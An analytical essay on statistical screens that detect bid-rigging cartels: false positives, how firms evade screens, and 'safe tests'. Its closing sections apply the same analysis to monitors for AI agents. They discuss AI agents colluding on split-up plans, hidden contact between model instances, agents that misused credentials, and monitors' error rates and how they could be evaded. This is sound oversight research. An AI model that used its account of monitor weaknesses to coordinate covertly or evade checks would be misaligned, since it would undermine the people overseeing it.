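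Limited capacity can produce the same pattern as bid rotation. A builder that wins a large contract may have no crews left for the next one, so it bids high or stays away, and a rival wins. By the time the first builder has finished, the rival is busy. The two firms then take turns winning without discussing it, and the busy firm's high bid looks like a cover bid.

Subcontracting is also ambiguous. A cartel can use it to pay the losers, but a winner may also hire a losing bidder because that firm has idle machines nearby. Fazekas and colleagues note that subcontracting can increase competition by letting firms cooperate and share knowledge, and they treat it as a warning sign only in combination with others. Their model also gave firms higher risk scores if their tenders drew very few or very many bids, since some cartels withhold bids and others submit extra ones. An honest firm in an unusually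 small or crowded market could therefore get a high score.

Business at OECD (BIAC), which represents companies, adds in its OECD submission that a firm may independently follow a rival's price, decline to bid, or deliberately bid high. BIAC has an interest in limiting investigations, but the point is sound. For instance, a firm might submit a high bid during a busy month to stay on a buyer's list. Firms can also keep prices high without any agreement by watching each other. This is legal in most countries, so a screen can correctly identify a pricing pattern even when the firms have committed no offense.

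Some flags result from a different offense. If a corrupt official steers contracts to a friend's company, other firms may stop bidding, and the resulting single-bid tenders look like those of a cartel whose members withhold bids.

### Do several screens together help?

A natural response is to act only when several screens agree. Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2023) argue in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* that this substantially reduces false positives, and that most of the reduction comes from adding the second screen. If two screens each have a false positive rate of 20 percent and their errors are independent, both will flag an honest tender only 4 percent of the time. Requiring agreement also lowers recall. If each screen independently catches 80 percent of rigged tenders, both will flag only 64 percent of them.

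The gain depends on why the screens make mistakes. The table uses the 10,000 tenders from the opening example. In the last two columns, 5 percent of the honest tenders have an innocent feature that triggers every screen, while errors on the other honest tenders remain independent.

| Screens that must all flag a tender | Rigged tenders flagged | Honest tenders flagged, independent errors | Precision | Honest tenders flagged, some shared errors | Precision |
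|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 1,960 | 7.5% | 1,960 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 128 | 392 | 25% | 722 | 15% |
| 3 | 102 | 78 | 57% | 527 | 16% |
| 4 | 82 | 16 | 84% | 496 | 14% |

Combining four screens turns a poor test into a good one if their errors are independent. When the screens share errors, precision never rises above about 16 percent, however many are used, because the same 490 honest tenders trigger all of them. Each added screen also causes more rigged tenders to be missed.

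Arve and colleagues also simulated correlated screens and found that a second one still reduced false positives by a statistically significant amount. But they used 10,000 tenders and repeated the simulation 50 times, so even a small reduction could be significant. If two screens each have a false positive rate *f*, and their false flags have a correlation *φ*, the chance that both flag an honest tender is

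*f*² + *φf*(1 − *f*).

Each screen in the simulation had a false positive rate of 25 percent, and the correlation between neighboring screens was 0.85. If that is the correlation between the flags themselves, the second screen lowers the rate only to about 22 percent. An independent second screen would lower it to about 6 percent.

Screens that use the same bids are likely to share errors. When rivals pay the same price for asphalt, for example, both the coefficient of variation and the gap between the highest and lowest bids shrink. A shared asphalt price wouldn't lead two rivals to bid from the same internet address, so CADE's extra check was probably worth more than another statistic on prices. Singapore's authority similarly uses software to look for matching passages in rivals' tender documents.

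Repeated flags on the same firms can help too. Suppose a group of honest firms bids together in ten tenders, each with an independent 20 percent chance of a false flag. The chance of eight or more flags is about 1 in 13,000. If the screen has an independent 80 percent chance of flagging a cartel in each tender, the cartel would get eight or more flags 68 percent of the time. But if the honest firms all buy from one supplier, the same innocent cause may produce a flag in every tender, and more data will only make them look guiltier. Safe tests, which competitive firms pass with near certainty given enough data, try to avoid this.

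Requiring every screen to agree also misses any cartel that doesn't trigger all of them. Fazekas and colleagues found that no single indicator worked well across their 73 cases, because different cartels leave different traces. They used a machine-learning model to weigh the indicators instead, but such a model needs known cartels to learn from.

### What a flag justifies

A flag usually justifies a closer look. In South Korea, an officer adds information about relationships between the bidders before deciding whether to open a case. The OECD (2025) recommends that officials who suspect bid rigging report it to the competition authority. A screen can also help close cases. CADE used one on fuel prices to reject groundless complaints about filling stations, and found signs of a possible cartel in only a few.

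A raid requires more evidence. Under European Union law, the European Commission must have reasonable grounds for suspecting an infringement, though it does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt at that stage. The EU's General Court applied this standard in *České dráhy v Commission* (2018). Arve and colleagues argue that two or more screens pointing to collusion should meet it, but they cite no ruling that approved a raid on such evidence alone. In the table above, when two screens flag a tender, the chance that it is rigged is 25 percent if the screens' errors are independent and 15 percent if some are shared. Whether that amounts to reasonable grounds may depend on what else the authority knows.

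Brazilian judges usually grant search warrants in cartel cases only after a cartel member has applied for leniency. In the outsourcing case, however, a judge authorized the searches based on CADE's statistics and data mining, a decision the OECD describes as exceptional.

A statistical screen is rarely enough to prove that firms colluded. EU law prohibits agreements and coordination between firms, so a competition authority has to prove some form of contact. In the 1993 *Wood Pulp* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is "the only plausible explanation." A screen with a known false positive rate can hardly meet that test. Italy's competition authority reports that its screening results can strengthen other evidence but rarely support a finding of infringement alone.

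Mexico came closest to an exception. Its competition authority found that drug companies had submitted identical winning prices to the national social security institute, had taken turns winning, and had ended up with similar market shares. Prices fell when a new competitor entered. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2015 and accepted economic analysis as proof. But the authority also had evidence that the companies knew each other, traveled together and communicated.

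If an authority uses a screen against a firm, the firm needs a chance to challenge the calculation. The OECD draws this lesson from a merger case in which the European Commission blocked UPS from buying its rival TNT. The EU courts annulled the decision because the Commission had relied on an econometric model that differed from the one it had shown the companies. This chance matters more as models become more complex. A firm can recalculate a coefficient of variation in minutes, but it would struggle to explain why a forest of a thousand decision trees gave it a high score.

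### The same arithmetic for AI monitors

AI monitors can have much lower false positive rates than these screens, but they have to check far more cases. At its strict threshold, Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor had a false positive rate of 1.47 percent in tests on human attackers who split hacking tasks among agents. Among 27,200 benign conversations, that rate would produce about 400 false flags. If the same traffic contained 50 attacks, the monitor, with its recall of 65.8 percent, would catch about 33. Counting each attack once, fewer than 8 percent of the flags would be correct, about the same share as for the bid-rigging screen in the opening example.

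Attacks are probably rarer than that in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the monitor caught 65.8 percent of the harmful ones, only about one flag in 220 would be correct. A company with a million conversations a day would get about 14,700 false flags daily. Reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy roughly 150 people full time.

The monitor in the test also refused the requests it flagged. Competition authorities investigate before they punish anyone, but this monitor would refuse an innocent user's request before anyone investigated. A refusal is a small penalty, and the user can often try again. Banning accounts on the same evidence would mostly punish innocent people.

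A second check that kept 90 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the false ones would reduce the 33 correct flags and 400 false ones to about 30 and 20, raising precision to 60 percent. But two language models that read the same transcript may both misclassify authorized security testing as an attack, just as a shared asphalt price can cause the same error in two screens. Checking a different source would be safer, for example by asking the customer whether it had ordered the test.

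An overseer looking for plans that agents have split up themselves might reasonably tolerate more false alarms than a cartel investigator would. Arve and colleagues consider false positives the worse error in cartel cases because they waste resources, while a missed cartel may still be discovered later. That argument is weaker if a missed plan could do irreversible damage. A company can also read its own agents' transcripts without a warrant, and a false alarm about an internal agent mainly takes up the reviewer's time.

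The base rate for such plans is unknown, and a company's estimate of it may change suddenly, because proof that one copy of a model misbehaved is also evidence about the other copies. Suppose a confirmed case raised the estimate from one episode in 10,000 to one in 100. If the monitor's error rates were the same for these plans, which nobody has tested, the precision of its flags would rise from 0.4 percent to 31 percent. The company would then have good reason to reopen flags it had already dismissed.

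## How firms evade screens, and screens built to withstand evasion

A screen can become less accurate once firms know what it flags. For example, the variance screen flags tenders with unusually close bids, so a cartel could try to evade it by telling its members to spread out their bids. Economists have studied this kind of evasion mainly in Japanese construction tenders, so their evidence is about firms, not AI agents or the people who use them.

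### Missing bids in Japan

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, examined 7,111 tenders that 14 Japanese municipalities held between 2004 and 2018, and 78,272 that a national ministry held between 2001 and 2006. The average reserve price, the most the buyer will pay, was about $230,000 in the city tenders and $1 million in the national ones. For every bidder in every tender, they calculated a margin:

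Δ = (the firm's bid − its lowest rival's bid) / reserve price.

The margin is negative if the firm won and positive if it lost. In the city tenders, half of all losing bids differed from the winning bid by 2 percent of the reserve price or less. But very few were much closer than that, so a chart of the margins has a gap around zero.

Rounding does not explain the hole. When Chassang and colleagues deleted the lowest bid from every tender and recalculated the margins, no hole appeared between the remaining bids. Later renegotiation does not explain it either, because the hole also appeared in tenders where they knew the price had not been renegotiated.

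Honest competition should fill the hole. Let *D*(*b*) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of *b*, and *c* its cost. If the firm chose *b* to maximize its expected profit on that tender, it cannot gain by asking for a higher price *b*′:

*D*(*b*)(*b* − *c*) ≥ *D*(*b*′)(*b*′ − *c*).

Since costs cannot be negative, it follows that

*D*(*b*′) / *D*(*b*) ≤ *b* / *b*′.

If firms are competing, one that raises its bids by 1 percent must expect to lose at least about 1 percent of its wins. In parts of the Japanese data, winners could have bid slightly more and still won almost as often. The argument holds whatever the firms' costs are and however much they know about each other, so this pattern is much harder to explain away than a low coefficient of variation.

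The losing firms also behaved oddly. If firms had bid 2 percent less, they would have won about four and a half times as often in the city tenders and four times as often in the national ones, which would have raised profits for any firm with a margin above roughly 3 percent. An agreement to lose would explain why they did not bid less.

The same reasoning gives a limit on how many of the bids can be competitive. In its simplest form, from the online supplement by Chassang and colleagues (2022), the limit is

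competitive share ≤ 1 − ((1 + *ρ*)*D*₁ − *D*₀) / *ρ*,

where *D*₀ is the share of tenders the firms won and *D*₁ the share they would still have won after raising every bid by a fraction *ρ*. Suppose they won 20 percent and would have won 19.9 percent with bids 1 percent higher. Then at most 90 percent of the bids were competitive. If the authority is willing to assume that prices never exceed costs by more than half, the limit falls to 83 percent.

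Bids that fail this test are not necessarily collusive, since a firm might misjudge its rivals. But the missing bids are associated with collusion. In the national tenders, the hole was much less visible among bids below 80 percent of the reserve price than among those above 90 percent. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the data: those that installed traffic signs and those that built bridges, floodgates or prestressed concrete structures. In three of the groups, the hole disappeared after the investigation began. It remained among the concrete firms, which had at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

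### Were the firms avoiding a screen?

Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, suggest that cartels left the gap on purpose because authorities were looking for bids that were too close together. They found the same gap in about 400 tenders from the city of Tsuchiura, where winning bids also seldom came very close to the reserve price. They call this evidence suggestive, but the dates of the national tenders count against their explanation. Those tenders ended in 2006, when the best-known paper on the variance screen appeared, and Switzerland did not begin developing its screen until 2008. Officials may still have been suspicious of near-ties long before variance screens existed.

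A cartel has other reasons to leave a gap between the winning bid and the rest. *Bid Uncertainty under Collusive Behavior in Public Procurement Auctions* (Muto, 2025) shows that colluding firms will keep the winning bid far from the others if a bidder might make a mistake or the buyer's judgment of quality is hard to predict. Swiss cartels left a gap of 3 to 5 percent for much the same reason. A lack of bids close to the winning bid is therefore good evidence of collusion but weaker evidence of evasion.

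Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) tested evasion in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* by telling a group of Japanese construction firms that a screen had flagged them, then tracking how their bids changed. The firms were bidding for ministry contracts that go to the bidder with the highest ratio of quality to price. When two honest firms nearly tie, chance decides which one wins, so narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. In a cartel, their average prices may differ, because if a low-quality firm is supposed to win, the better firms have to bid much higher prices to be sure of losing to it.

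The screen flags that price difference. Before the investigation, in tenders entered by Nippo, a paving company that the authority later prosecuted over other contracts, narrow losers asked for about 3.7 percent more than the winner. After the investigation, the difference was 0.2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

Kawai and Nakabayashi tested just over 4,000 firms and selected 240 whose results looked clearly suspicious. They sorted these into 26 groups of firms that often bid together, and in February 2019 they wrote to the 107 firms in 13 of the groups. Each letter explained the test and included the firm's own results. According to their 2023 draft, the test statistic for these firms then fell from about 8.25 to 1.56, just under the cut-off of 1.65 that had first put firms under suspicion. For the firms that received no letter, it fell only from 5.80 to 5.66.

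The firms had apparently changed their bids without giving up collusion. Their prices did not fall and their proposals did not improve, but more of the losers submitted bids above the reserve price, which had no chance of winning. The 2023 draft also compared how much work narrow winners and narrow losers had recently won. In that comparison, the firms that received letters still showed signs of taking turns.

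Kawai and Nakabayashi argue, however, that the cartels could pass the screen only by lowering the winning bid or having the losers submit invalid bids. A shortage of valid rival bids is itself a well-known warning sign, so an authority that also screened for it would have left the cartels fewer ways to evade detection.

### When a screen helps a cartel

Some screens can help a cartel. As Ortner and colleagues summarize them, theoretical papers by Cyrenne (1999) and Harrington (2004) both concluded that investigating large, rapid price changes can raise a cartel's profits, because its members can use the threat of an investigation to deter each other from breaking their agreement.

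An example based on the model in *Screening Adaptive Cartels* shows how. Two firms compete for a series of contracts. Each contract costs them the same to carry out, and the buyer will pay at most €1 million above that cost. Both firms value profit on the next contract at only 40 percent of the same profit today.

Suppose two firms agree to bid the maximum and let chance decide who wins. Each then expects €0.5 million per contract, so the whole series is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about €0.83 million, to each firm. But a firm that secretly bids slightly less earns almost €1 million at once. Its rival then bids at cost on every later contract, so the cheat earns nothing more, but it has still made more than it would have by keeping to the agreement. Both firms know this, so the agreement never starts.

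Now suppose the authority announces a test for price breaks. After the third contract, it will fine both firms €2 million if the winning price has moved by more than €0.1 million from one lasting level to another. A firm that undercuts on the first contract still sets off a price war, but the fall in price now leads to a fine. The fine comes two contracts later, so it costs the firm 0.4² × €2 million, or €0.32 million, in today's terms. This reduces the gain from undercutting to €0.68 million. Keeping to the agreement for three contracts is worth €0.77 million, so neither firm undercuts.

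On the third contract, both bid €0.9 million, the largest drop the test allows, so undercutting further would again bring a fine. The screen never flags anyone, and the buyer pays close to the maximum for contracts it would have got at cost if the authority had done nothing.

### Safe tests

In the example, the test also punishes the firm that behaved competitively by undercutting. Ortner and colleagues propose that authorities use only tests that a competitive firm can count on passing. Suppose an authority observes a firm in *M* tenders. A test is asymptotically safe if, in every situation the authority considers possible,

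P(the firm fails | the firm is competitive) ≤ *G*(*M*), where *G*(*M*) → 0 as *M* grows.

A situation includes all the firms' costs and everything they know about each other. A firm is competitive if each of its bids gives it the highest expected profit on that tender, given how the others bid. A competitive firm must pass the screen even if the others are colluding.

Ortner and colleagues prove that safe tests create essentially no new opportunities to collude. A cartel lasts only if its members fear being punished for cheating on it, and the price-break test added a fine to that punishment. Under a safe test, a firm that cheats on the cartel can bid competitively for as long as the authority is watching and will almost certainly pass. The extra punishment is then at most *G*(*M*) times the fine, which becomes negligible as the data grow. Any agreement that is stable under a safe test must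 therefore be close to one that would have been stable without it. Honest industries also lose at most this negligible amount.

This argument remains in the online appendix to the published version (Ortner, Chassang and Kawai, 2025). According to the appendix, the accompanying limit on cartel profits depends on a technical continuity condition that does not always hold.

The 2022 draft also goes through the best-known screens and asks which are safe.

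| What the screen flags | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes in price | No | An honest firm's prices also jump if a cartel around it has a price war |
| Low variation or a large relative distance | Unlikely | These screens judge a whole tender, including rivals' bids |
| Firms that react differently to the same costs | No | An honest firm facing a cartel does not bid as the cartel's members do |
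| Bids that move together for no known reason | Yes, if costs are independent once known differences are removed | A firm that talks to no one has no way to match the others |
| Bids unrelated to costs | Probably not | A cartel's prices may influence an honest firm more than its own costs do |
| Firms taking turns to win | Unlikely | An honest firm may adapt to a cartel's rotation |
| Taking turns, among nearly tied bidders only | Yes | Chance decides who wins a near-tie |
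| Too many near-ties | Yes, if bids are costly to prepare | A firm that often lost narrowly would bid less |
| Too few near-ties (missing bids) | Yes | A firm that never won narrowly would ask for more |

An unsafe screen does not always help a cartel. For example, a cartel could not threaten a firm with a screen that checks whether bids follow costs, because the firm can always choose to bid that way.

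The tests on nearly tied bidders work well on known cases. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes tenders to supply milk to schools in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati agreed in the 1980s to let each other keep their existing customers. Outside Cincinnati, narrow winners and narrow losers were about equally likely to be the existing supplier. Around Cincinnati, roughly four in five narrow winners were the existing supplier, compared with one in five narrow losers.

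In some Japanese tenders, every first bid exceeded a secret reserve price, so the firms had to bid again. The lowest bidder in the first round was lowest again more than 95 percent of the time, even when the two lowest first bids had been almost equal. The firms in second and third place switched places about half the time, as one would expect if chance had separated them.

Safe tests are also easy to combine. An authority can flag every firm that fails any of several safe tests, and the combination remains safe. It can also start with a quick but unsafe screen and act only against firms that then fail a safe test, but it has to run the safe test on all of a firm's tenders. If it used the relative distance to select tenders with a wide gap between the winning bid and the losing bids, and tested only those for missing bids, honest firms would fail too.

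### A test that can break up a cartel

To be useful, a safe test must do some good as well as avoid harm. Ortner and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which such a test makes collusion impossible, and found one with the test for too many near-ties.

The test relies on the cost of preparing a bid. If that cost is at least *κ*, a firm enters a tender only if winning would earn it at least *κ*. Such a firm will cut its bid by a small amount Δ whenever the cut raises its chance of winning by more than Δ/*κ*. So it can tie with its lowest rival, or lose to it by less than Δ, in at most a share Δ/*κ* of its tenders. Highway builders in California spend an estimated 2.2 to 3.9 percent of a project's expected cost preparing a bid. With *κ* at 2 percent of the reserve price and Δ at 0.1 percent, an honest firm should tie or lose that narrowly in no more than 5 percent of tenders.

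Two identical firms that collude by both bidding the reserve price tie every time and fail the screen. They cannot take turns staying away, because in the model the buyer cancels a tender with only one bidder. To pass the screen, they have to accept a lower price in most of the monitored tenders.

If the firms were only just patient enough to collude, this small loss leaves too little future profit to deter undercutting, so they have to agree on a still lower price to remove the temptation. That makes the agreement worth less in the tender before, so the price has to fall there too. Profits shrink faster than prices because the cost of preparing bids stays the same. With enough tenders, the cartel's profit at the start falls almost to zero.

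However, the proof covers very few cartels. With preparation costs of 2 percent, two firms can collude if they value profit on the next tender at least 51.020 percent as much as profit today, but the proof holds only up to about 51.023 percent, whatever thresholds the authority chooses. Firms that value future profit more than this could pass the screen by keeping their bids 0.1 percent apart, which costs them very little.

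That response would leave a gap in the data, and the firms would then fail the test for missing bids. Safe tests are attractive in practice mainly because an authority can add one for each way of evading the last. But these tests require only what honest firms must do, which is to win narrowly sometimes and not lose narrowly too often. A careful cartel could stage enough close results to satisfy both conditions.

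### What a safe test cannot do

The theorem implies that careful cartels will pass the test. If the fine is large, a cartel that expected to fail would do better to compete, so any cartel that survives bids in a way that passes. Ortner and colleagues conclude that in the long run a safe test should almost never flag anyone. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and the authority cannot judge the test by how many cartels it catches.

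Keeping false positives rare also requires data from many tenders. Suppose the authority flags a firm if it ties or narrowly loses more than 10 percent of its tenders, when an honest firm has at most a 5 percent chance of doing so in each one. A direct calculation puts the false positive rate at no more than about 1.1 percent after 100 tenders, though the looser bound in the proof guarantees a rate below 1 percent only after about 3,700. But the average bidder in the Japanese city data entered only 23 tenders, after which an honest firm could still have a 10 percent chance of being flagged. An authority could pool firms to get more data, but it would then know only that some firm in the pool had failed to compete.

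The guarantee also depends on the model of competition behind it. Chassang and colleagues assume that winning one contract does not affect a firm's later costs and that firms judge their chances correctly on average. The test for missing bids still works fairly well if the first assumption is false. A builder's wish to gain experience by bidding low would explain a failed test only if the experience were worth more than the entire cost of the job. The second assumption is more doubtful for firms that have just entered a market or that never learn what their rivals bid.

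Nor does a failed test prove an agreement, which American law also requires, as Chassang and Kawai point out.

### Should authorities keep their screens secret?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published a screening tool that public buyers could run on their own tenders. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar, objected that the tool could not learn from cartels that investigators uncovered and that publishing it showed firms what to avoid. The authority withdrew the tool, though for practical reasons, and is now testing a replacement, the Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool.

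The Japanese experiment supports the worry about publishing details of a screen. Once firms learned how a screen worked and how they had scored, their results on it soon became less suspicious. In their 2023 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi advise regulators not to share detailed results if firms can easily hide the evidence and keep colluding. An ability to learn from exposed cartels would have helped the British tool less than one might hope, because it would have learned most about the cartels that were easiest to catch.

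Secrecy has drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot check how often a secret screen accuses honest firms, and the secret may not last, because once an accused firm has seen the calculation, its lawyers and rivals will soon know the method. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method and its error rates, keep quiet about which markets are under examination and when, and give an accused firm the full calculation. Safe tests suit this arrangement because the theorem already assumes that firms know the test. Publishing it therefore gives a cartel no new way to discipline its members, although it still helps them to pass.

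Authorities may gain more by making tenders less predictable. Public records of every bid let a cartel check that its members bid as agreed. In *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025) found that winning bids fell significantly when a Japanese ministry began to score the quality of proposals. The scores were partly subjective, so a cartel could no longer be sure that its chosen firm would win.

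### What would a safe test for AI agents be?

A safe test for AI agents would be one that an honest agent almost always passes, given enough data, whatever its task and whatever the agents around it do. None of the monitors in the earlier sections has this guarantee. Their false positive rates are averages over particular collections of tasks, so an unusual but innocent task could trigger a false alarm every time.

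Economists can build safe tests because they can assume that no honest bidder would turn down free profit. To build similar tests, overseers of AI agents would need to identify a behavior that no legitimate task could call for.

Clear permissions might provide one. If a company records which credentials each task may use, an honest agent has no reason to use any others, and the agents that used Hugging Face's credentials in July would have failed. But this rule applies only to single acts, so it would not detect a plan split into parts that each stay within their permissions.

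A test for hidden contact between instances may also be possible. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and separate instances can draw their random numbers independently. Given everything two honest instances have read, their choices should therefore be statistically independent, even if they are copies of one model. An overseer could rerun each instance on the same inputs to estimate how often it takes each action, then check whether the two had matched more often than those rates predict. A persistent excess would mean that information had reached them by a route missing from the records. The July agents would have passed this test because their messages were in their transcripts, and instances that coordinated only by reasoning alike would also pass.

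Tests that compare the agents' behavior without such reruns share a flaw with several of the unsafe screens. If one agent copies another, a test for matching behavior flags both, even if the copied agent did nothing wrong. Colluding agents could in principle use this to threaten an informant, much as the firms in the example used the fine, but only if the informant cared about being flagged.

It is also unclear how readily agents would adapt to a test. The people who spent two months trying to beat the stateful monitor could see its scores, whereas a letter was enough to make the Japanese firms adapt.
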